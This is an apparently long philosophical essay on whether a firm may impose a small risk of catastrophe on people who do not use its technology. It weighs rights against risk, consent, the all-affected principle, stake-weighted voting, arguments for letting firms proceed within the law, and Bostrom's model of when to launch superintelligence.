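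But almost everything people do carries some risk to others. A driver might hit a pedestrian, and someone making toast might start a fire that kills the family next door. If the right to refuse covers every risk, nobody may drive or make toast without the permission of everyone they might harm. Philosophers call this the *paralysis problem*. According to a project description from Stockholm University, one version arises from the assumptions that nobody may ever infringe a right and that the right against a risk is as strong as the right against the harm itself.

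Sune Holm examines two ways rights theorists could avoid paralysis. They can say that the right applies only to risks above a certain probability, or that every risk infringes the right but people may infringe it if they have a good enough reason and compensate those affected. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless somebody can give an adequate account of the threshold.

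A threshold fits awkwardly with how rights usually work. Holm observes that stealing a hairpin is theft, just as stealing a car is, and nobody asks whether the hairpin's value exceeds some minimum. Smith adds a more troubling case, in which the threshold is 1 in 500,000 and the man with the revolver first picks it at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. With six chambers in each, the chance of killing his neighbour is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but he still has no right to pull the trigger.

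A threshold can also let people avoid infringing anyone's right by spreading a danger over more people. Smith takes an example from David McCarthy, in which a man can dump a toxic chemical into a pond he shares with one neighbour or into a river with a million people downstream. The neighbour would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, and each person downstream a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold lies between these figures, only dumping in the pond infringes anyone's right. But if he dumps the chemical in the river, the chance that somebody downstream is harmed is about 63 per cent, provided the individual risks are independent.

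McCarthy instead counts every risk as an infringement of a right and allows some infringements. His example is a person who suddenly falls ill and, with no time to ask, takes a life-saving drug from someone else's large stockpile. She infringes the owner's right but acts permissibly. Smith doubts that this reasoning extends to risks taken to make toast, because if a mild preference for toast over bread can outweigh a neighbour's right, the right is worth very little. Holm argues that McCarthy's scheme of compensation brings the paralysis back. The objection is plausible, since a driver who owed something to every pedestrian she passed would never finish paying.

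### Thresholds and compensation in a catastrophe

Neither escape does much better when the harm is catastrophic. If the threshold were 1 in 10,000, the firm's project would infringe the non-users' rights by the critics' estimate but not by the firm's, so whoever supplied the estimate would decide whether the non-users had a right to refuse. A threshold also doesn't depend on how many people share the danger. A threshold of 1 in a million per person would treat a risk to one stranger the same as an equal chance of killing everyone alive.

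Rights theorists could set a stricter threshold for graver harms. That helps only if a person's claim is stronger when others would die with her, since their deaths don't make her own any graver. It may be stronger, because a catastrophe would also kill her children and destroy everything she had hoped to leave behind. But a right that depended on what happened to so many other people would be much less individual than a patient's right to refuse.

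Any compensation for a risk of extinction would have to come in advance. Suppose people value the prevention of one expected death at $10 million. A 1 in 100,000 risk of death is then worth $100, and the firm would owe its 10 million people $1 billion. On the critics' estimate, it would owe each of them $10,000, or $100 billion in all. Paying would at least make the firm bear a cost it now passes to others. But someone who would not accept the risk at any price would still be exposed to it, with a claim to payment instead of a right to refuse.

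Smith proposes to measure risk by how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much special explanation it would require. If a player of Russian roulette kills somebody, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If a toaster kills the neighbours, the deaths do need one, such as a fault in the wiring and a reason nobody raised the alarm. Smith holds that people have a right against risks in which harm would be fairly normal. This allows people to use toasters but forbids Russian roulette, however many revolvers are involved. It also removes the advantage of spreading danger across more people, because if it would be normal for somebody downstream to suffer harm, it must be normal for some particular person to suffer it.

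Smith's account is the most promising escape, and it usefully distinguishes among dangerous technologies. A meltdown at a well-run nuclear plant would need a substantial explanation, such as several safety systems failing at once. If the makers of a machine had no idea what it would do, a disaster might need no more explanation than a losing spin of the revolver. But the account is too lenient to be a complete guide to catastrophic risk. Many small faults can together make an abnormal accident fairly probable, and how much explanation a disaster needs does not depend on how many people it kills. Smith allows for a separate right against high probabilities, which would address the first problem but again raise the question of where to set the threshold.

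### Consent that nobody gives

If individual refusal is unworkable, implied consent might partly replace it. Officials or analysts infer this consent from how people behave elsewhere. Someone who drives to work accepts a certain risk of death, so perhaps she has in effect accepted an equal risk from a new technology. Wong objects that this requires an objective scale for comparing very different dangers, and assumes that people's values stay the same from one part of life to another. It also leaves the decision to whichever experts do the comparing. A simpler objection is that the driver benefits from the risk she takes, while non-users get nothing from the technology that endangers them.

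Hypothetical consent is what a person would have agreed to under suitable conditions. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, begins with a patient who arrives at hospital unconscious and needs a blood transfusion. The doctors may surely treat her if she would have agreed. But relying on hypothetical consent faces two well-known objections. The first is that consent is a power that has no effect until somebody uses it, just as a runner gets no medal for a race she would have won in other circumstances. The second is that if the patient would have agreed because she wants to live, her wish to live already justifies the transfusion, so her hypothetical consent adds nothing.

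Enoch answers by dividing autonomy into two concerns: *non-alienation*, or whether what happens to a person fits her deepest commitments, and *sovereignty*, or whether she has the final say. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but never sovereignty. For example, doctors who withhold blood from an unconscious Jehovah's Witness because of her known faith respect her commitments, even though she cannot decide at the time.

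A firm could show the same respect to non-users, for instance by learning that a community would regard the loss of its burial grounds as worse than many deaths. This would respect them more than counting deaths would. But the firm could not infer from this whether they would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, because the answer depends on which conditions the firm imagines. Wong doubts that everybody could accept any one set of conditions, because people's ideas of a good life differ so widely. Informed people such as Aaronson and Kent disagree so much about the acceptable risk of extinction that a firm could probably imagine conditions that supported whichever answer it wanted.

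### Consent through representatives and groups

Wong describes how David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed informed consent as an ethical requirement for geoengineering research in 2009, then gave it up in 2013. They now ask that legitimate political institutions make the decision, representing everyone affected and respecting their moral rights. People under such institutions keep some influence, and their representatives can still refuse on behalf of them all, but no one can refuse as an individual. Wong thinks whether this is enough depends on the political order a person already favours. Someone who believes in representative government may be satisfied, but someone who thinks legitimacy comes from taking part in the deliberation will not be. A risk to the whole world raises a further difficulty, because no existing institution represents everyone on Earth in this way.

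A group can also consent collectively. Wong cites Kyle Whyte's proposal that early geoengineering research that might give outsiders control over Indigenous peoples' basic needs should follow a consent process based on those peoples' own laws and ways of deciding. This gives the power to refuse to the community rather than to each person. It is workable because the community, like a town with a local veto, already has a recognised way of deciding. But a member who disagrees is no better off than any other outvoted person, and humanity as a whole has no recognised way of deciding.

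Jukka Varelius defends collective informed consent against the charge that it must give everyone a veto. He thinks vetoes are appropriate in some collective decisions, but that in others a person's power should depend on how much she has at stake. For example, someone who owns land that means nothing to her should not be able to veto its use if others need it to survive. This attractive principle would prevent a person with a trivial worry from blocking a hospital.

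The result for the firm's project depends on what counts as a stake. If everyone whose life is in danger has an equal stake, the non-users win by four to one, as in an ordinary vote. If a stake is the change in a person's chance of dying, then on the firm's estimate each customer has 49 times the voting power of a non-user. The customers' votes add up to 980 expected deaths avoided and the non-users' to 80 expected deaths caused, so the project goes ahead by a margin of 900, the net number of lives the firm calculated it would save. If people vote for their own safety, collective consent weighted this way gives the same result as an impartial decider who asks nobody. Varelius still gives power to people who have something to lose, but he gives up the right to opt out, which Hansson considers essential to informed consent.

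In *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) looks for differences between medicine and technology other than the number of people involved. Nearly everyone agrees that curing disease is worthwhile, and a patient who goes to a doctor has already accepted the basic premises of medicine. People agree less about what technology is for. Opponents of third-generation mobile phone masts, for instance, dismissed them as a luxury for addicted gamers. Asveld therefore wants people to be able to debate a technology's purpose as well as its risks, which partly answers Hansson's complaint about finished proposals.

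But Asveld would give each person less authority than a patient has. In medicine, she argues, experts can describe a risk in fairly uniform terms and leave the patient to judge whether it is worth taking. In technology, that description depends on disputed assumptions about how people will use a device or what might make it fail, so an individual who refuses may be rejecting the experts' estimate and not just the risk. Asveld concludes that public views on technology should be welcome but not decisive. Her premise supports only part of this conclusion. If estimates rest on disputed assumptions, the experts should no more have the last word than one resident should. Non-users then have a strong claim to challenge the firm's figure of 1 in 100,000 and to get an answer before the project starts, even if none of them can stop it alone.

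## The case that everyone affected should share in the decision

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should share in making it. Someone who doesn't use a firm's technology would therefore help decide whether its project goes ahead, along with the firm's customers and everyone else the decision affects. She could be overruled, so the principle avoids the stalemate that comes from giving everyone a veto. But applying it requires an account of who is affected and how much influence each person should have.

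### From Roman law to Robert Dahl

Historians of the principle often start with a maxim of Roman law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Its origins were narrow. In 531 a law of the emperor Justinian gave each of a child's joint guardians a veto over ending the joint guardianship. Another passage of Roman law entitled the users of an aqueduct to a hearing on certain decisions about its management.

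A right to be heard was easier to apply widely than a requirement of approval. Medieval courts could not wait indefinitely for someone who was overseas or in the Holy Land. The English jurist Bracton left the words about approval out of the maxim and asked only that the court summon everyone whom a matter touched. Anyone who stayed away lost the chance to speak, and the case continued. The maxim covered people whose rights the law already recognised, so judges did not have to work out from scratch who was affected.

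The modern principle has no such limit. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024), the introduction to a Cambridge University Press volume on the subject, notes that many people credit it to the political scientist Robert Dahl. In 1970 Dahl wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. He thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw awkward consequences. For example, people who pay more tax might deserve more say, because public decisions affect them more. A Latin American friend had also told him, half seriously, that his people should be able to vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

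In *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (in Fung and Gray 2024), the political philosopher Robert Goodin asks why people usually vote with their neighbours. Neighbours used to have the most frequent and certain dealings with one another, so it made sense for them to make rules together. Goodin thinks distance is a poor guide to who should vote now that people can do great harm from far away.

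The nuclear power station at Barsebäck, on the south coast of Sweden, is a good example. Arrhenius points out in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that all of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of it. Danes would arguably have suffered most from a serious accident. But Swedes chose the site through their parliament, set its maintenance rules and eventually decided to close the plant, while Danes had almost no democratic influence over these decisions.

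### Why being affected might earn a say

The Danes may have been owed only consideration, not a vote. In *Autonomy, Affectedness, and Associations* (Fung and Gray 2024), Clarissa Rile Hayward describes critics who think consideration is enough. One of them, Kit Wellman, accepts that people have duties to those outside their borders but thinks they can fulfil them without giving outsiders a political voice.

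In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, the political theorist Warren bases the claim to a say on two interests. *Self-development* means acquiring the capabilities a person needs to realise her potential. *Self-determination* means governing her own life, which includes deciding with others about the conditions they share. Because people depend on one another, nobody can secure either alone. Warren holds that everyone has an equal moral claim to both, and so a claim to inclusion in decisions that seriously affect them. This claim grows with the size of the effect, so losing food, shelter or security gives someone a much stronger claim than missing a new film because the cinema is full.

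A catastrophe would end both self-development and self-determination for everyone it killed, so Warren's argument clearly applies to catastrophic risk. If a firm weighed non-users' interests perfectly, an instrumentalist such as Arneson would see no grounds for complaint. Warren can answer that taking part in governing one's life is itself one of the interests at stake, and that a firm cannot satisfy it by deciding well on someone's behalf. Besides voting, Warren lists public argument, protest, legal standing and representation by advocacy groups as ways to have a say.

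Robert Nozick's best-known counterexample concerns a woman who receives four proposals of marriage. Her choice will greatly affect all four men, but hardly anyone thinks the five of them should vote on it. Arrhenius replies that the principle allows different kinds of influence, so the woman can have a veto while the suitors send flowers and poems. Anna Stilz, in Fung and Gray's volume, doubts that the suitors are owed any say at all. She also does not think the 35,315 applicants Harvard rejected in 2016 should have had a say in its admissions policy, though rejection certainly affected their interests. On her view, individuals and groups have a right to decide some matters for themselves, even when the decision affects others.

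Stilz is persuasive about marriage, but her argument does little to defend someone who imposes a catastrophic risk. She accepts that no group may make decisions that significantly harm outsiders or threaten their essential rights, but she disputes that outsiders need a vote to enforce that limit. Suppose factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia. In a joint referendum, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians and keep the factories running. An international commission might treat the Bolivians more fairly if they could put their case to it and appeal its rulings. Stilz's objection is therefore mainly to giving outsiders a vote, since the Bolivians would still have a hearing if the commission had to answer them.

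She also doubts that a vote shared with seven billion people would give anyone control over her life. If friends at a restaurant vote on what one of them will eat, that person is less autonomous than if she orders for herself. But this example works because each friend can have a different meal. At Trinity everyone shared one atmosphere, and the test would either go ahead or not, so a share in a collective decision was the most control an ordinary person could have had.

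Stilz thinks a share in a decision has little value unless the voters are committed to a common political enterprise. She imagines the United States annexing its zone of occupied Germany in 1945 after a referendum in which Americans outnumbered Germans. The vote would not have made the annexation legitimate. Her argument is a serious problem for a worldwide vote, since humanity has few such commitments. But it doesn't support leaving the decision to one country, because everyone else would then lack a vote as well as a common enterprise.

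### When the risk is small

In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) applies the principle to competent adults whose interests a decision is "likely" to affect significantly. Read literally, that would exclude every non-user, since each faces a risk of 1 in 100,000 on the firm's estimate and 1 in 1,000 on the critics'. It would presumably exclude Copenhagen too, although Lagerspetz mentions the increased risk from nuclear reactors as a standard case for the principle.

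A lower threshold would include more people, but it would also bring back a problem with rights against risk, which is that whoever estimates the risk decides who is above the threshold. Arrhenius suggests scaling a person's influence to the probability that the decision will affect her interests. Most people would then have little or no influence over most decisions. Someone in Copenhagen would have had much more say over the Barsebäck nuclear plant than someone in Madrid.

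Weighting each person's say by what they could lose and how likely they are to lose it seems the better approach. Influence is relative, so when a danger threatens everyone, a low probability reduces all claims by the same factor and leaves each person's share unchanged. Everyone alive in July 1945 therefore had an equal claim to a say over the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, whether the chance was three in a million or a thousand times smaller. A small probability reduces someone's share only when other people have more at stake.

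Scaling each person's say to their stake also means that the principle does not require a world referendum on trivial acts. If Häggström had a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing a street, the combined stakes of 8 billion people would still be far smaller than his own interest in crossing.

### Who is affected before the options are fixed

Lagerspetz sets out a puzzle that Goodin raised in 2007. Suppose a committee is choosing between an option that would change only Anna's life and one that would change only Ben's. If only people whose lives actually change count as affected, nobody can tell who should take part until the committee has decided. Including everyone whom any possible option would affect would avoid this problem, but the committee could spend its money and time on countless other things, so almost everyone has a possible interest in what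 it does. Goodin accepted that, in principle, democracies should "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

Arrhenius thinks this goes too far. On his account, a decision affects someone if the available options differ in value for her. Suppose one policy gives group X a benefit of 10 and costs group Y 10, while another gives X a benefit of 5 and leaves Y alone. Group Y has 10 at stake whichever policy is chosen, and people to whom the choice makes no difference have nothing at stake. This solves the logical puzzle but leaves a lot of power with whoever draws up the options. A company that asks residents to choose between two reactor designs has already ruled out having no reactor. Hansson made the same complaint about finished proposals. Goodin's wider principle would let people vote on the proposals themselves.

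For a risk of human extinction, the dispute hardly matters, because everyone alive is affected on either account. It is harder to decide who is affected by smaller catastrophes. Frederick Whelan objected that people would need a vote to decide who is affected, then another to decide who could take part in that vote, and so on without end. Arrhenius replied that evidence and analysis should settle the question, not a vote. That is reasonable when the evidence is clear, but if experts disagree about how far fallout would travel, someone still has to decide who counts as affected before anyone can vote.

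Lagerspetz thinks the principle cannot guide that choice. If the ideal is a vote of all humanity and this is impractical, a national vote is not necessarily the next best thing, because the reasons against a world vote may also be reasons to leave the decision to a town. Arrhenius would answer that an ideal can help people compare arrangements without specifying a perfect boundary. By that standard, giving Copenhagen some say over Barsebäck would have been an improvement, even if nobody could specify exactly how far from the plant the right to a say should extend.

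Including too many people can also be a problem. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people but on which a million unaffected people may also vote. Goodin answers that the unaffected have no reason to prefer either side, so their votes will be random and cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters bring prejudices and mistaken beliefs about their interests. Even random votes would not reliably cancel out, because a million of them typically leave a gap of around 1,000 between the two sides. If the affected people split 600 to 400, a million random votes would overturn their choice about 42 per cent of the time, and the choice would be safe only if nearly all the unaffected people abstained.

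Some harms do not come from any single decision that people could vote on. Hayward's example is the segregation of Detroit's schools, which owed much to parents and officials pursuing reasonable aims in a society already divided by race. She therefore wants people to help shape the wider relations of power that affect them.

### A say only for those under authority

A rival view, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say only to people under the decision-maker's authority. Lagerspetz illustrates it with the French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges, who argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. A state claims the right to command people and punish them for disobeying, so it owes them a part in making its laws. This is a strong argument for letting people vote in the country where they live. It also supports equal votes, because the law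 binds everyone there.

The all-subjected principle offers much less to people endangered by someone else's technology. Under it, the residents of Copenhagen would have had no claim to a say over Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant, because Sweden did not govern them. Similarly, a firm can expose people who don't use its technology to the risk of death without giving them any orders. People who live under the firm's government could at least vote on the laws that regulate it, but people abroad could not. Warren accepts that the all-subjected principle sets clearer limits than the all-affected principle, but thinks it loses relevance as a result.

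Even those limits are less clear than they look. Arrhenius observes that anyone who went to South Africa and broke its laws could face prosecution there. In that sense, everybody on Earth is subject to South African law. Goodin adds that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, since they think the first must be supplemented by the second in any case. This seems right, because being bound by a law is one way of being affected by it.

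Lagerspetz prefers to base equal votes on citizenship. A democratic government acts in the name of all its citizens, even when it makes rules for soldiers or immigrants that don't directly affect most citizens. This explains why citizens may vote on decisions in which they have no personal stake, but it does not show that outsiders with a great deal at stake should have no say.

### Foreigners and people not yet born

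Lagerspetz, who is Finnish, accepts that decisions in Washington may affect him more than decisions in Helsinki. He thinks this may oblige the American government to consider his interests, but that it gives him no right to take part in American politics.

Fung and Gray use Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* to show where that arrangement could fail. In the novel, a billionaire in Texas uses an enormous gun to fire sulphur into the atmosphere and cool the planet. Some regions get a milder climate, while others get worse storms. Foreign governments have no democratic way to influence the project, so they send spies and, in one case, soldiers. Real geoengineering would also create winners and losers in countries that had no part in the decision.

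The proposed remedies would give foreigners very different amounts of power. Goodin would consider letting them vote on the kinds of law that regularly affect them. Warren looks to treaty organisations, international agencies and cross-border campaigns. Stilz favours international courts or regulators, perhaps with guaranteed representation for non-Western states. Danes with a vote on Swedish nuclear law could help defeat a proposal, but if they could only complain to an international regulator, their influence would depend on whether Sweden had to obey it.

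People who do not exist yet cannot take part, so Lagerspetz concludes that the principle does not cover them. A government could appoint someone to represent their interests, and this might improve its decisions, but he does not count it as participation because future people cannot authorise the representative. *Defining the demos* (2012) likewise argues that only agents can have a vote, and that democrats should therefore pay more attention to what a group may do than to who belongs to it. A legal ceiling on the risk of extinction would limit what a group may do, and would protect future people without requiring anyone to guess how they would vote.

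In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö goes further and argues that people alive now cannot affect those who will live several generations later. If so, leaving them out of a decision would not breach the principle. A common argument for views like this is that present choices change who will be born, so a person in the distant future could not complain that a different choice would have made *her* better off. The view is hard to accept for catastrophic risks, because radioactive waste could poison somebody in a thousand years, whoever she turned out to be, and extinction would prevent every later generation from existing.

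In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose trustees for people who cannot represent themselves, much as Roman guardians spoke for children. For future generations, they suggest that the whole electorate should act as trustee. On Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10 million billion future people, each of the 8 billion people alive would act for about 1.25 million others. If influence depended on stakes, votes on extinction risks would then be close to equal, because the differences between voters' own stakes would be tiny compared with the stakes each held in trust. But voters who took the role literally would face the same enormous numbers that make counting expected deaths difficult.

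### Influence in proportion to stakes

If being affected earns a person a say, someone who might lose her life should arguably have more influence than someone who might lose a small convenience. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes, meaning how much their interests depend on which option is chosen. They think equal votes suit a general election because citizens have roughly equal stakes in it. The same rule gives people complete control over matters that affect only themselves, such as what to think.

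Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, use an example to show the advantage of weighting votes by stakes. Three people vote on three proposals. Each has an enormous interest in a different proposal passing and a slight interest in the other two failing. With equal votes, every proposal loses two to one, and everyone is defeated on the issue she cares about most. With votes weighted by stakes, all three proposals pass.

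Brighouse and Fleurbaey also give a mathematical argument. Let *I<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) measure how well person *i* fares under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that can give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. When people choose between *x* and *y*, the weight of person *i*'s vote is

|*f*(*I<sub>i</sub>*(*x*)) − *f*(*I<sub>i</sub>*(*y*))|.

If everyone votes in their own interest, *x* wins when its supporters' total gain is larger than its opponents' total loss, which means the sum of *f*(*I<sub>i</sub>*) across everyone is higher under *x* than under *y*. The vote therefore selects the option that is best on this measure of the social good. It also avoids cycles in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A.

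### The firm's project under weighted voting

If votes are weighted by the change in each person's chance of dying, the project can proceed on the firm's estimate, as it did under Varelius's collective consent. The table adds two other probabilities of catastrophe and gives the totals in expected lives. It assumes that everyone votes for her own safety, with no extra weight for the worst off.

| Probability of catastrophe | Each customer's stake | Each non-user's stake | Customers' total | Non-users' total | Result |
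|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (firm) | 49 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 980 for | 80 against | Proceed |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 | 800 for | 800 against | Tie |
| 1 in 1,000 (critics) | 50 in 100,000 | 100 in 100,000 | 1,000 against | 8,000 against | Stop |

By the firm's estimate, giving extra weight to the worst off would change the result only if a non-user's stake counted more than twelve times as much as a customer's equal stake. By the critics' estimate, both groups oppose the project.

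Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people need a vote even if officials can already measure everyone's stakes, because stakes show how much a decision matters to people but not which option they prefer. A planner may know that a new road matters greatly to the people along its route without knowing whether they want it. In the firm's project, however, subtracting a customer's risk of death from her chance of rescue shows both the size of her stake and whether the project makes her safer. A vote here adds something only if people can bring their own judgement of the risk.

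Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing wrong with letting people vote according to conflicting beliefs, if those beliefs are reasonably informed. But officials would still need a probability to set the voting weights, and the two sides dispute that probability, so choosing a figure could largely decide the vote. If officials used the firm's figure, the 8 million non-users would have only 80 of the 1,060 units of voting weight. Even if all of them voted against the project, it would pass with the support of just over 54 per cent of customers. If officials used the critics' figure, non-users would have 8,000 of the 9,000 units and could stop the project even if every customer wanted it.

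This supports Lagerspetz's main criticism of weighted voting, which is that such schemes assume people already agree on the issues, the interests affected, the size of the effects and a fair way to balance them. Ordinary politics is largely about those questions. Measuring people's stakes may also benefit the wealthy. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, voters once had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on the taxes they paid. The official justification was partly that public decisions affected large taxpayers more.

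Angell and Huseby think their proposal would not let the rich dominate, because money is a poor measure of what someone has at stake. A small group of poor people who might lose a site important to their traditional way of life could have a stronger claim than a billionaire with an investment at risk. This is a fair answer to the old tax-based systems. It does not help with the firm's project, where people agree that lives are at stake but disagree about how likely they are to die.

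Another scheme would avoid the need for an official probability. Angell and Huseby describe a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give each person the same total voting power, which she could divide among issues as she chose. A non-user who believed the critics could put most of hers into stopping the firm. But someone who lived near several dangerous plants would have to spread the same amount across all of them. Angell and Huseby reject the scheme because they think a person's influence over one decision should not depend on how many other decisions affect her.

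Warren accepts that people with more at stake should have more influence, but not that they should have more votes. He argues that the public sees an equal vote as recognition of equal moral worth, and that unequal votes would undermine support for social justice. People can have extra influence in other ways, as when parents, who have the same vote as anyone else in an election, also influence their children's school through a parent-teacher association.

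Lagerspetz also keeps a weaker version of the principle. He thinks people usually have a right to be heard on decisions that significantly affect their lives. Depending on the case, this could include a right to information, to appeal, or even to demand that the decision-maker reconsider. The firm could not hear 8 million people individually, so non-users would need representatives. But nobody would have to settle the probability of catastrophe before the hearing, and the representatives could challenge the firm's estimate of it there.

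## The case for letting firms proceed within the law

A firm could accept that non-users have a strong claim to safety and still deny them a say in its decisions. On this view, it owes the public obedience to the law, reasonable care and payment for any damage it does. Beyond that, the firm may decide for itself how to run the project, and anyone who wants stricter rules can ask a legislature for them.

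The economist Milton Friedman argued for this division of labour in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), which describes executives as employees of a company's owners, who usually want as much profit as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who cuts pollution further than the law or the company's interests require is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers, and deciding alone how to spend the proceeds. Taxing and spending are jobs for governments, which voters can control. By the same reasoning, a firm that organised a ballot for 8 million non-users would be spending its owners' money on a scheme that no legislature had approved.

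But Friedman's defence of the market depends on people taking part voluntarily. In his ideal market nobody can coerce anyone else, and people who don't expect to benefit can stay out, which non-users can't do in a catastrophe. Friedman accepts that some matters need politics because unanimity isn't always feasible, so he would presumably tell non-users to take their objections to their legislature. The firm would still need to justify endangering them in the first place.

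### The freedom to take risks

Robert Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people have no right to a say in decisions that somebody else has the right to make. He gives the example of an orchestra whose commercial success depended on its conductor, Arturo Toscanini. If Toscanini retired, most of the musicians would probably have to take much less desirable jobs, but that would not give them a right to vote on his retirement. Likewise, someone who lends out a bus for a year can take it back at the end, however much the borrowers have come to rely on it.

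Nozick excludes acts that violate people's rights, such as killing them. The firm therefore can't rely on the Toscanini example until it shows that it has a right to impose a *chance* of killing people.

Klaus Steigleder provides part of the missing argument in *Risk and Rights* (2012). He argues that a general ban on imposing risk would itself wrong people, because it would certainly restrict what they can do in order to prevent harms that will probably never happen. Everyone sometimes imposes risk as a driver and sometimes bears it as a pedestrian, so if the pedestrian's rights always came first, everyone would have less freedom than they could have. Steigleder concludes that each person has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk, and that other people must not stop her.

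The limits depend on how bad the harm would be and how well the person can control it. A woman may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she is careful and could replace it, but not if it is a first edition inscribed to the owner's grandfather. A driver may risk killing a pedestrian because careful driving keeps that risk under control. Steigleder calls risks within these limits *F-risks*, for freedom, and thinks people may generally take them. He calls all other risks *W-risks*, for well-being, and thinks nobody may impose them without a sufficient reason. They include any risk of killing a great many people at once, even if it looks controllable. The firm's project is therefore a W-risk on either estimate.

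A W-risk can still be permissible. The people exposed might agree to it, or the firm might claim an emergency, since Steigleder thinks a very good chance of saving many lives could perhaps justify a smaller risk to others. He does not extend this to practices that endanger people permanently, which must leave everyone exposed better protected overall, with society supporting anyone who gets hurt. Industrial society may well meet these conditions, because it gives nearly everyone warm homes and a reliable food supply. The firm's project on its own does not, because non-users get nothing from it. The firm could reply that its project is part of a market economy that benefits non-users in other ways, but Steigleder denies that a justified practice justifies every risk people take within it.

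Steigleder's argument is a good defence of ordinary business, but it does not justify firms in imposing catastrophic risks. It does not follow that the public must take part in the decision. Steigleder makes governments responsible for controlling such risks, and prefers precautions that are too strong to ones that are too weak, unless the precautions could themselves cause a catastrophe.

### The cost of waiting

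Hearings and votes take time, and people may die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how long to wait before launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks it could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. Without it, 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom therefore likens building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

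His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

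Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Under his formula, the best time to launch is after a little over nine years, when the risk is about 19 per cent. By then, another year of research would lower the risk by only about two percentage points, while about one person in forty would die during that year. He advises moving quickly towards the capability and being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, though he says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

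The model shows that delay can be deadly, which advocates of public participation sometimes forget. It is much less convincing as a guide to what anyone may do to other people, because a higher average life expectancy does not justify a launch to the people it kills. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would therefore pass his test, because average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 56 (4 per cent of 1,400).

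Bostrom also counts only people already alive. In an earlier essay, he argued that preventing extinction is far more valuable than speeding up technology, an argument that *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* summarises and disputes.

The surgery comparison has another gap, because a heart patient decides about her own operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Bostrom finds that people's interests conflict, since the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Humanity is therefore unlike a single patient, because people with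 different interests must all accept the same launch date.

Delay can do harm in the firm's project too. Suppose its product would save 100 customers a year for ten years, and a hearing would delay it by six months. If the firm's estimate is right, the delay would lead to 50 deaths. If the critics are right, a hearing that exposed the error and stopped the project would prevent a net loss of 9,000 lives. A hearing that reliably found the error would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average, if there were more than about a 0.6 per cent chance that the critics were right. It is optimistic to assume such reliability, but even if the hearing found the error only one time in ten, the chance would need to be only about 5 per cent. The harm from delay is a good reason to keep hearings short, but a weak reason to have none.

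### Innovations nobody voted on

In November 2026 Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei said that no one had, and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions. An opinion article in Townhall (2026) replied that nobody should have elected them. It argued that fear tends to outweigh everything else, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. It also cited a remark often attributed to Henry Ford that people would have asked him for faster horses.

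This argument has some historical support. Electric light, antibiotics and the internet spread without a referendum, and few people would now give them up. But leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer also spread without a vote, and they did a great deal of harm before governments banned them. Governments had time to act because the damage built up gradually and many people survived to object to it.

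The record therefore supports letting firms experiment when society can correct their mistakes. It provides little evidence about technologies that could kill everyone, because no one would survive to record such a failure. Townhall relies on the market to punish bad risks and on government to regulate their effects. But the market gives little protection to people who don't use a product, since they have no purchases to withhold. They would have to rely on the courts and regulation.

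### When damages exceed a firm's assets

If a firm had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have a financial reason to be careful even with people it never consulted. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explains why this fails when the harm is larger than the firm's wealth. In his example, someone with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of damage. Because that person can lose only $30,000, he treats the accident as if it would cost that much. He will therefore take too little care, and may take up activities not worth their risk to society.

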